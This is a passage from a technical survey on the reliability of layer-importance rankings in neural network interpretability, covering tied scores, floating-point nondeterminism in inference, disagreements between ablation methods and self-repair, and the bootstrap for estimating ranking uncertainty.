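The clearest published example of a tie affecting an ablation result is in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang trained small models to track nesting depth in sequences of brackets, then trained a probe on each layer. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts the nesting depth from a layer's activations. Jiang then found the layer with the most accurate probe, removed the direction that the probe used there, and measured how much the model's accuracy dropped. Removing one direction is a much smaller change than ablating a whole layer.

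Probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture, so the "best" layer was a tie. One of the models was a four-layer Mamba, which is not a transformer but also has a stack of layers. Jiang trained it four times from different random seeds:

| Seed | Layer chosen | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 300 | 2 | 0.12–0.14 |
| 100 and 200 | 3 | 0.000 |

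The relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by the intact model's margin over chance. If the two drops at layer 2 were 0.12 and 0.14, the four runs would average 0.065 with a standard deviation of about 0.075. That average would describe neither of the two layers the runs had measured, and a reader would wrongly take the spread to mean that the seeds had produced quite different models.

Transformers can have the same problem. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the probe's accuracy was at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onward. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 30 percent at layer 7 and by 19 percent at layer 11, although these averages over four seeds are imprecise.

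Where Jiang has to name one layer, the rule is to take the shallowest one whose probe accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. With $a_\ell$ for the accuracy at layer $\ell$:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : a_\ell \ge \max_j a_j - 0.005\}$$

The rule always picks the same layer for the same scores. The chosen layer also has a clear meaning, since it is the first where the nesting depth becomes easy to read. On two other tasks, the last layer alone had the highest score, so the rule changed nothing.

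But the rule doesn't show that the chosen layer matters more than the others in the band, and it can hide a large difference between them. Another reasonable rule, such as taking the deepest layer in the band, could give a very different ablation result. The 0.5-point limit also separates nearly equal layers, since it includes a layer 0.49 points below the maximum but excludes one 0.51 points below. Even with the rule, the chosen layer in Jiang's Mamba-type models is layer 1 in some cases and layer 2 in others.

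### Breaking ties at random

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) tested how much a tie-break rule matters. They looked for a small set of attention and MLP parts that was enough for an intervention to change a model's behaviour. They started with a larger set and repeatedly dropped the part whose removal reduced the intervention's success rate the least.

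They counted two parts as tied if their effects were within 0.5 percentage points of each other, which is about two of the 463 prompts used for the selection. Their original code settled ties by name. If that means alphabetical order, every attention part ("attn") came before every MLP ("mlp"), which would favour one kind of component at each mixed tie. They then repeated the selection three times with random tie-breaking and compared all four results:

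| Model | Steps with a tie | Average Jaccard index | Parts in all four sets | Parts in only some sets | Success on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 0.88 | 12 | 3 | 76.4–79.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 55% | 0.66 | 8 | 9 | 89.6–92.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 0.71 | 9 | 8 | 87.1–89.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 0.81 | 8 | 4 | 85.9–88.7% |

The choice of tie-break changed which parts were in the set but had little effect on how well the set worked. In Phi-4-mini, more than half of the parts that appeared in at least one set were missing from another. A claim about the core of eight to 12 parts found in every set is therefore much safer than a claim about the full list. There were only three random runs, and more might shrink the core further.

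In *BLADE* (2026), the choice of layers affected the result even less. The method selects four layers whose activations help predict when a model has reasoned enough to answer. Across ten runs on the same data, the selections overlapped little and the layer rankings were almost uncorrelated, but the predictions were about equally good. Many layers probably carry the same information, in which case no single set of four is the right one.

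### The same prompt can give different answers

Ties and near-ties also make results harder to reproduce, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

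A language model's outputs can vary with the size of the batch, the group of prompts it processes together, because batch size can change how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up its sums. The same inputs in the same batch give exactly the same result each time on the same system. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a common explanation for varying outputs, that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for running language models.

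The company asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With GPU routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

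Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the hardware as well. They ran four models in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
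| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, which helps explain the largest figure. The first two models also write very long solutions, where one changed token can alter everything after it. For the first model on MATH500, more than 90 percent of the answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Yuan and colleagues trace the divergence to small gaps between the top two tokens.

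An ablation study that scores only the next token avoids this build-up of errors, but not the initial flip. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two standard ways of computing attention that should give the same result. In BF16, the two methods produced different next tokens on 8.0 percent of prompts, while in FP32 every logit agreed to within 0.0001. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format in a small Llama-type model. Where the outputs diverged, the two formats usually had the same top two tokens in reverse order.

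### When rounding could change a layer ranking

Nobody seems to have measured how the number format used to run a model changes its layer-ablation ranking, so the effect has to be inferred from the closest related results. Yang and colleagues found that rounding in the KL formula affected layer rankings, but that error arises after the model has run. *PAHQ* (2025) covers edges in circuits, which are smaller components than layers. It explains how 8-bit arithmetic can round the small effect of removing an edge to zero, so the search no longer shows whether the edge matters.

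Rounding is most likely to change a ranking when the metric is accuracy, many prompts have small margins and the layers are only a few answers apart. Suppose ablating one layer lowers accuracy on 500 prompts by 3.0 points and ablating another lowers it by 3.4, a difference of two answers. At Felicio's median rate, about six prompts would have an exact tie between the top two tokens. Those six ties could easily reverse the order of the two layers, but they could not close a gap of 20 points, or 100 answers.

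Ties are most likely to affect the results for layers with tiny effects. Felicio found that exact ties account for most of the changed tokens when the disturbance to a model is very small. A drop of one or two correct answers after an ablation may therefore come mostly from rounding.

Some answers may also change because the intact and ablated models are run differently, for example if the intact model runs in large batches with fast attention code and the ablated model runs one prompt at a time with slower code that allows editing. Using the same code, batch size and hardware for both removes this difference. Researchers can check the ablation code by replacing the layer's output with itself, which should change nothing.

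FP32 makes accidental ties much rarer but needs more memory and time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size may still give different results on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that guarantees the same results across GPU types.

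### Why the top layer tends to look too good

Near-ties also bias the score of whichever layer comes first. Each estimated effect is the true effect plus an error, $\hat{\mu}_\ell = \mu_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$. Even if the errors average zero for every layer, the layer that ranks first will more often be one whose error happened to be positive. On average, the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true effect:

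$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\ell \hat{\mu}_\ell\big] \ge \max_\ell \mu_\ell$$

The bias is greatest when many layers are equally good. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner will look better than it is by this much on average:

| Number of tied layers | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 2.04σ |

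With ten tied layers and an error of one percentage point, the winner would look about 1.5 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they often are when every layer is tested on the same prompts. It is close to zero when one layer is far ahead, since that layer would win with almost any sample.

Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to predict when asking a model to check an image more carefully would change its answer. They did not ablate any layers. For each of the 32 layers, they used how widely attention was spread as the predictor, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random changed case above a random unchanged one. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5.

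| Layer | Pilot, 100 examples | Larger sample, 489 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| 23 | 0.643 | 0.796 |
| 30 | **0.675** | 0.298 |
| 31 | 0.516 | 0.317 |

Layer 30 scored highest in the pilot but later scored well below chance. The pilot was too small to choose a layer. On the full version of this benchmark, the extra instruction changed about 6 percent of answers, so the pilot probably had only about six changed answers. With so few, a useless layer's score would have a standard error of about 0.12, and the best of 32 useless layers would often score above 0.675.

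However, selection bias does not easily explain a drop to 0.298, because a retest would only pull the inflated score back towards its true value. Huang and colleagues may instead have scored each layer in whichever direction predicted better, which would explain why all 32 pilot scores are above 0.5, several of them barely. In that case, layer 30's 0.675 could be 0.325 in the other direction, close to the later result. Layer 23, which they chose instead, fits the usual pattern of selection bias better. It scored 0.796 on the larger sample but only 0.60 to 0.67 on the full test sets.

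*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the bias more cleanly, using probes on models of brain recordings. It compared choosing the best layer on the test data with choosing it on separate data, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing on the test data raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine combinations, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because it was chosen on the test data, while in 11 others it still beat the output when chosen on separate data.

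Separate data can correct the top-ranked layer's score but may not identify the best layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) also ranks layers with probes, and its top three candidates differed by less than 0.015 in every model and by only 0.0005 in Qwen 2.5 14B. With gaps that small, a different layer could easily rank first on another sample.

### Ways to handle ties

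The usual remedies solve different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous metric | Exact ties caused by counting answers | Near-ties, and possibly a different question |
| Shared ranks | An arbitrary order among equal scores | Near-ties |
| Tolerance band | Differences too small to trust | The choice of width, and layers at its edge |
| Rule fixed in advance | Choosing the most convenient layer afterwards | Whether the chosen layer really matters more |
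| Whole curve | Hidden alternatives to the top layer | The need to choose, if the next step uses one layer |

In the invented example, switching to logit difference breaks the exact tie between C and B, but it also puts A first because the two metrics measure different things. C and B are still nearly tied, since a gap of 0.075 is small for a test of four prompts.

Tied layers can share a rank, which keeps accuracy as the metric and shows the tie. Layers B and C tie for first, so each gets a rank of 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, and A is third. Rank correlations can account for such ties, but accuracies of 0.500 and 0.499 would still get different ranks.

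A tolerance band treats near ties as ties, but comparing layers in pairs can give inconsistent results. In Wietrzykowski's table for SmolLM2-135M, layer 4 scores 22.7 percent, layer 21 scores 23.5 and layer 13 scores 24.4. With a tolerance of one point, layer 21 ties with layers 4 and 13, but those two don't tie with each other. Measuring every layer's distance from the top score, as Jiang does, avoids this. The width of the band should reflect the uncertainty in the differences between layers, which depends on the prompts and the metric.

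If a later step needs a single layer, the researcher can fix the rule for choosing it before seeing the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only training data to choose the earliest layer with the highest score, so the choice cannot inflate the test results. A more elaborate rule may not help. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selects a layer for each token, and its choice can jump between neighbouring layers with similar scores. A version that favoured layers with steadier scores gave no consistent improvement.

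If no later step requires choosing a single layer, the simplest option is to report every layer's score. The ablation sweep has already produced these scores, and readers can see whether the top layer is clearly ahead or is tied or nearly tied with others. Jiang reports most results this way and uses the 0.5-point rule only where the analysis needs one layer.

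## Do other ablation methods and importance measures agree?

Ablations with different replacement values can rank layers similarly even when the effect sizes differ. The rankings agree less for attention heads. Ablation results can also conflict with importance measures that don't remove anything. For example, the layers that do the most damage when removed are often not the ones that fine-tuning changes most.

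### What each replacement value removes

A layer's output on prompt $x$ splits into its average over some reference prompts and its deviation from that average:

$$F_\ell(x) = \bar{F}_\ell + d_\ell(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the average and the deviation from it. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from another prompt.

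A layer may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Zeroing the layer removes this constant offset, so later layers receive unfamiliar input. This can damage the model's output for reasons largely unrelated to what the layer computed about the prompt.

This can change a ranking. Suppose, for example, that two layers each write a single number, and the damage is the squared distance between the usual number and its replacement. Layer R always writes 10. Layer S writes +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half.

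| Replacement | Damage from ablating R | Damage from ablating S |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 4 |
| Mean | 0 | 4 |
| Resample | 0 | 8 |
| Best constant | 0 | 4 |

Only layer S distinguishes between prompts, but zero ablation ranks R far above it. Resampling doubles the damage from ablating S because half the replacements have the wrong sign.

The reference prompts determine what counts as constant. If they are all IOI sentences, the average output still carries whatever those sentences share, such as their grammar. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider this an advantage of mean and resample ablation because it lets a researcher isolate one task from general language processing. It also makes these methods less suitable for finding everything a layer does.

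Li and Janson proposed the last method in the table, optimal ablation. It replaces a layer's output with the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model as close as possible to its intact predictions:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, F_\ell \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing, the misleading information that a replacement value inserts.

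Optimal ablation has its own limits. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent, which takes extra computation for every component. They acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since any value might carry some information to the later layers. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can also preserve anything the task's prompts all share.

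### Agreement between rankings of heads

By 2024 researchers had good evidence that ablation results depend on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues studied tests of published circuits, in which a researcher usually ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the rest can still do the task. They identified six choices behind each test:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
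- whether to ablate a whole part, one connection or a full path
- the replacement value
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, which had used seven different combinations of ablation choices. They found that circuits' scores were highly sensitive to changes that look minor, and concluded that the choice of ablation helps determine which task a circuit has to perform. For instance, the original study of the IOI circuit described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. These tests score a set of parts together, so they don't show how much the ranking of individual layers by importance would change.

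Li and Janson directly compared how ablation methods rank the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They compared each ranking with the one from activation patching, using activations from a version of the prompt with new random names. The last column gives the reciprocals of their published median ratios.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with patching | Typical effect, as a multiple of optimal ablation |
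|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 3.0 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 5.6 |
| Average over prompts with new names | 0.833 | 3.2 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 1 |
| Patching | 1 | 1.1 |

Zero ablation differs most from the other methods on both measures. Mean and resample ablation agree with patching about equally well, although resampling typically gives an effect nearly twice as large. Resampling also had twice the effect of mean ablation in the invented example, but there mean and optimal ablation had equal effects. In GPT-2 small, the effects of mean and optimal ablation differ by a factor of three, so the later layers' response must be more complicated than a function of squared distance alone.

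Patching does not give the true order of importance, however, because a patched output can still carry useful information about the prompt. The correlations also cover all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Many of these probably have tiny effects, and their order can largely determine a rank correlation even though nobody would choose them for further study.

### Whole layers under zero and mean ablation

Zero and mean ablation agreed more closely in a test on whole layers. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained small models that divide the work of a transformer between two streams, one that stores context for later tokens and one that predicts the next token. For each layer, Kim replaced the contribution to one stream at a time with either zero or its average over 256 held-out texts.

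The models differ in how the streams interact. In Two-tower models, each prediction layer reads the context layer at the same depth, while in Sequential models every prediction layer reads the last context layer. The SPS model uses the same weights for both streams. The first two columns of numbers give the Spearman correlation between the zero-ablation and mean-ablation rankings.

| Model | Context layers | Prediction layers | Loss increase from zeroing the first context layer | Same layer, mean ablation |
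|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPS | 0.97 | 0.98 | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.59 | 8.33 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | 0.89 | 0.93 | 3.85 | 6.16 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 layers | 0.97 | 0.86 | 5.71 | 6.60 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | 1.00 | 0.91 | 3.79 | 4.03 |

In four of the five models, mean ablation of the first context layer did more damage than zero ablation. Kim points out that mean ablation erases differences between token positions and also inserts a nonzero vector. Kim concludes that the relative importance of layers is more reliable than the size of each effect.

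These correlations are high but don't guarantee agreement about the top layer. With 12 layers, the correlation could be 0.89 if the top layer fell to sixth place and the others kept their order. A reader needs both sets of scores to check for such a change.

The random seed used in training can affect ablation results more than the replacement value does. In the 12 + 12 Sequential model, zeroing the last context layer raised the loss by 2.26 with one seed and 0.56 with the other. Mean ablation raised it by 2.38 and 0.71. The increase differed by a factor of three or four between seeds, but by at most about a quarter between zero and mean ablation.

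Kim's comparison of rankings leaves out the ordinary transformer trained as a baseline. The results are encouraging for layer ablation, but someone would have to repeat the test on standard language models to show how far the results apply to them.

### When a wrong signal does more harm than none

In factual recall, replacements from similar prompts can disturb the model more than zeros do, even though researchers often choose them because they should disturb it less. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) changed the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each GPT-2 small layer separately, 24 parts in all, and only at the last token of the prompt.

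The intact model's top answer to the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" is "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

With $y$ for the intact logit difference and $y'$ for the logit difference after the intervention, their score for each part is

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

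The table gives scores on the same 500 pairs of prompts. The zero-ablation scores follow from the published differences.

| Replacement | First MLP | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Output from a similar prompt | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Average output | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The first MLP scores well above the attention part of layer 9 in every row, and it ranks first among all 24 parts in the top two rows. Zero ablation does the least damage for both parts.

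The first MLP's rank under zero ablation is less clear, because Guo and colleagues put it ninth in one passage and first in another. Both ranks could be correct if they were calculated differently. In one of their experiments, the zero-ablation ranking uses the average drop in logit difference, so increases and decreases can cancel. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the average drop is 0, but the average squared change is 4.

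Under zero ablation, the attention part of the first layer and the MLP of layer 8 rank highest by average drop. Zero and mean ablation therefore appear to give different results for which part matters most, but the difference may come from the scoring formula rather than the replacement value.

Guo and colleagues interpret the large effect of swapping the first MLP's output as a sign that this MLP carries content the later layers use. At the last token, much of that content seems to be about the relation, such as "is owned by". The score was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared only the subject, and 0.081 when they shared only the relation.

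Li and Janson would attribute much of the same effect to spoofing, because the swap gives later layers a signal from a different question. The two interpretations are compatible, because a swap can show that later layers rely on a signal but exaggerates how badly the model would do if the signal were missing.

Guo and colleagues also tested the rankings by zeroing all but the top few parts at the last token. The model had to choose between the right answer and one wrong answer, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The intact model scored 91.2 percent.

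| Parts kept | Chosen by swapping | Chosen by zero ablation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

With two parts, the swap ranking did much better than the zero-ablation ranking, which was no better than random selection. With four or eight parts, the two rankings were about equally good, though with eight the swap ranking preserved 76 percent of the intact logit difference, compared with 64 percent for the zero-ablation ranking.

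How swapping compares with zeroing also depends on the task. On IOI, zeroing did more harm than swapping for the first MLP, but less for the attention parts of layers 9 and 10.

### Self-repair

The backup heads described earlier are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters.

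One study compared two importance measures on 1,209 factual prompts, treating attention and MLP parts separately. The direct measure multiplies a part's output by the output vector of the model's top token, which gives the part's own contribution to that token's logit. The other measure is how much the same logit falls when the part's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

The ablation effect ought to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since removing a part also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. If $D$ is the direct contribution, $B$ the further damage to later layers and $R$ the amount they restore, then

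$$\text{ablation effect} = D + B - R$$

Self-repair can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, neither ablation causes further damage:

| | Direct contribution | Restored by later layers | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer T | 2.0 | 1.4 (70%) | 0.6 |
| Layer U | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Layer T contributes twice as much to the intact model's answer, but ablation ranks layer U first.

McGrath and colleagues recalculated every later part's direct contribution after each ablation to find where the repair came from. When they ablated layer 18's attention part on one prompt, layer 20's attention part contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

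Late MLPs caused another form of compensation. Some of them normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when an earlier attention part was no longer raising it. This offset some of the loss without any other part taking over the attention part's work. Together, the two forms of compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

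Early layers showed the opposite disagreement. Ablating them had large effects, but a ranking by direct contribution would put them near the bottom. Their direct contributions were close to zero because they affect the answer almost entirely through later layers.

The model developed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout was an obvious explanation for self-repair because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by itself.

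Some of the disagreement between the measures is noise. The effect of a resample ablation varied a lot depending on which prompt the replacement came from, so McGrath and colleagues averaged it over replacements from 15 other prompts. But random variation would not make later layers compensate so consistently. At layer 23, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed.

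Ablation and direct contribution therefore measure different things. The ablation effect is the right measure for an engineer who wants to delete a layer, because it includes any self-repair that will also occur in the deployed model. A researcher who wants to know how the intact model produces its answer also needs the direct contribution.

### What single ablations can miss

Self-repair is one example of how the effect of one component can depend on the state of another. Changing one component at a time may not reveal such interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions single patches can miss.

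Suppose component A feeds component B, their outputs are single numbers $a$ and $b$, and B normally copies A. Consider two possible rules for the model's output:

$$y_1 = a + b \qquad\qquad y_2 = a + b + 3a(b-a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
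| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The rules differ only when the researcher patches both components at once. If the researcher patches only A and B responds, $b - a$ is zero, and if they patch only B, $a$ is zero. The extra term is therefore zero in both cases, whatever value they use.

In real models, B doesn't follow A so exactly, so single patches can detect the interaction to some extent, though they can still do so poorly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention parts in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, joint patching would have made the interaction predicted from the connection between the two parts more than ten times as visible, in mean square. This result concerns how well an experiment could detect an interaction and doesn't show that the models contain one.

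To measure an interaction directly, let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when A has value $u$ and B has value $v$, with 0 for the normal value of each. The contrast is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

It is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. With both values set to 1 in the example above, $T$ is 0 under the first rule and 3 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues applied the contrast to two groups of heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17.4 percent. In a follow-up with 24 new prompts, the interaction was small by preset limits in all eight templates. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

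This good result doesn't rule out self-repair. Kadu and colleagues held the later head's output fixed, so it couldn't respond to the change in the earlier head. They tested only whether the rest of the model combines the two outputs additively.

For layer ablation, a simpler contrast that includes self-repair is the interaction $e_{ij} - e_i - e_j$, where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the effects of ablating two layers separately and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of ablating both. Suppose two layers back each other up, so that the effect is 0.1 logits for removing either one but 3 logits for removing both. The interaction is then 2.8 logits, but both layers would look safe to delete in a ranking based on single ablations. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, so testing them all is feasible for a small set of prompts.

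### Layers that matter and layers that change

Fine-tuning offers a very different way to rank layers, since it changes some of them much more than others. Abbes and colleagues compared this ranking with an ablation ranking. Their ablation measure, which they call necessity, is the rise in loss when the model skips a layer. Their fine-tuning measure, plasticity, is the size of the change in the layer's weights:

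$$P_\ell = \|\Delta W_\ell\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

In every ordinary transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters, how much skipping a layer hurt performance had a negative Spearman correlation with how much fine-tuning changed that layer. The layers that hurt performance most when skipped were mostly near the input, while fine-tuning made its largest changes near the output. The correlations stayed negative without layer 0, so the large effect of skipping that layer does not explain the pattern by itself.

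LoRA did not cause the negative correlations either. When Abbes and colleagues retrained 13 models by updating all the weights, the correlations stayed negative in the transformers for which they had ablation results. The correlation was close to zero in the two largest transformers, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Early layers were still the most necessary in these two, but fine-tuning also substantially changed some of them.

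One explanation is that fine-tuning makes large changes where they do little harm. Abbes and colleagues estimated how sensitive the loss is to each layer's weights, and found that skipping the more sensitive layers did more harm and that fine-tuning changed those layers less. A small weight change in a sensitive layer can affect the output as much as a large change elsewhere, so a layer with a large update did not necessarily contribute most to what the model learned.

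The pattern varies with the type of network. In Mamba-style models, which process text with a recurrent state instead of attention, the correlation was positive in nearly every case. A hybrid of recurrent and attention blocks showed both tendencies. Its attention blocks made up 17 percent of the layers and received 36 percent of the fine-tuning changes, but accounted for only 10 percent of the total ablation effect.

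Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned six layers on one task and then on another, and measured forgetting by how much the model's loss-based score on the first task worsened. In transformers, fine-tuning the six layers ranked most plastic caused significantly more forgetting than fine-tuning the six ranked least plastic. The choice of layers made no significant difference in Mamba-style models.

Their advice on where to fine-tune is less convincing. They recommend avoiding the early layers that the model depends on most. But the least plastic layers caused less forgetting, and these will often be the same early layers when the two rankings run in opposite directions.

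In transformers, importance measures based on gradients agreed more with ablation. The size of a layer's activations and TELL-TALE both agreed more with plasticity, even though TELL-TALE is a method for choosing which layers to eliminate for a given task. If a paper reports only "layer importance" without naming the measure, its ranking could therefore be either of two nearly opposite orders.

Ablation rankings can nevertheless stay the same when fine-tuning changes the weights. Nepal and colleagues found that ablation identified the same layers as important for mathematical reasoning before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. A layer's weights can change a lot without making the layer more or less necessary than its neighbours.

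Abbes and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues (2025), who learned which layers matter during alignment training and found that the important layers overlapped highly across datasets. Both results show that a single measure of importance can be stable, but not that different measures agree.

### Replacing a layer or changing the order

Engineers looking for redundant layers can replace one layer with another or swap the positions of two layers. Garcia compares these two tests in *No Free Swap*. A short calculation shows that they measure different properties.

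Suppose layer $i$ comes just before layer $j$, and let $h' = h + f_i(h)$ be the stream after layer $i$. Using layer $i$ a second time in place of layer $j$ changes the result by

$$f_i(h') - f_j(h')$$

This is small only if the two layers would add nearly the same vector. Exchanging their positions keeps both layers. Let $J_i$ and $J_j$ describe how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. For small additions, the exchange changes the result by approximately

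$$J_i\, f_j(h) - J_j\, f_i(h)$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers has little effect if neither responds much to what the other adds. This can be true of layers that do completely different jobs, and deleting either one could still do serious damage. The robustness to neighbour swaps that Lad and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that any of the layers is redundant.

Garcia's rankings of layer pairs show both sampling error and a real difference between texts. The rankings from 20 and 100 prompts correlated at 0.92, but the top pair differed between a varied set of prompts and WikiText-2.

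### Measurement error or a different question

Repeating each method on new prompts helps show whether two methods disagree because of sampling error. If their results differ from each other much more than each method's results vary between sets of prompts, sampling error is not the main reason. Abbes and colleagues found evidence of this kind, as their plasticity rankings were consistent with one another but disagreed with ablation.

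Repeating an experiment won't expose an error that affects every run in the same way. When Kadu and colleagues first compared joint with single patching, joint patching seemed to detect a pattern less well than single patching in 105 of the 185 runs. But the single patches had covered a wider range of values. When both methods used the same range, the number fell to 9.

| Disagreement | Most likely reason |
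|---|---|
| Resample ablations with different source prompts | Measurement error, which averaging over more sources reduces |
| Joint and single patching with unequal ranges | Measurement error, which more prompts would not fix |
| Zero and mean ablation | Different questions, because only zero ablation removes the layer's constant output |
| The two zero-ablation ranks of the first MLP | Probably two ways of averaging the same effects |
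| Ablation effect and direct contribution | Different questions, with some noise from resampling |
| Ablation effect and change in fine-tuning | Different questions |
| Replacing a layer and exchanging two layers | Different questions |

Zero ablation is the hardest case to classify because its suitability depends on the purpose. It removes the layer's constant output as well as what the layer computes from each prompt. Deleting the layer also removes both, so zero ablation is the right measure for an engineer who plans to do that. But losing the constant output distorts the estimate for a researcher who wants to isolate the prompt-specific computation, and using more prompts would make that estimate more precise without removing the distortion.

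## How is sampling error in a layer ranking estimated?

The most direct way to measure the sampling error in a layer ranking is to repeat the experiment on many new sets of prompts and count how often the order changes. Researchers rarely have enough prompts for that, so they use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the prompts they already have. The bootstrap reuses the scores from the ablation sweep, so it needs no further runs of the model.

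### The bootstrap as an algorithm

The starting point is a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer, holding the effects $e_\ell(x_i)$.

1. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, so that some of the $n$ prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each column of the new table and rank the layers, letting tied layers share a rank.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for example 10,000.
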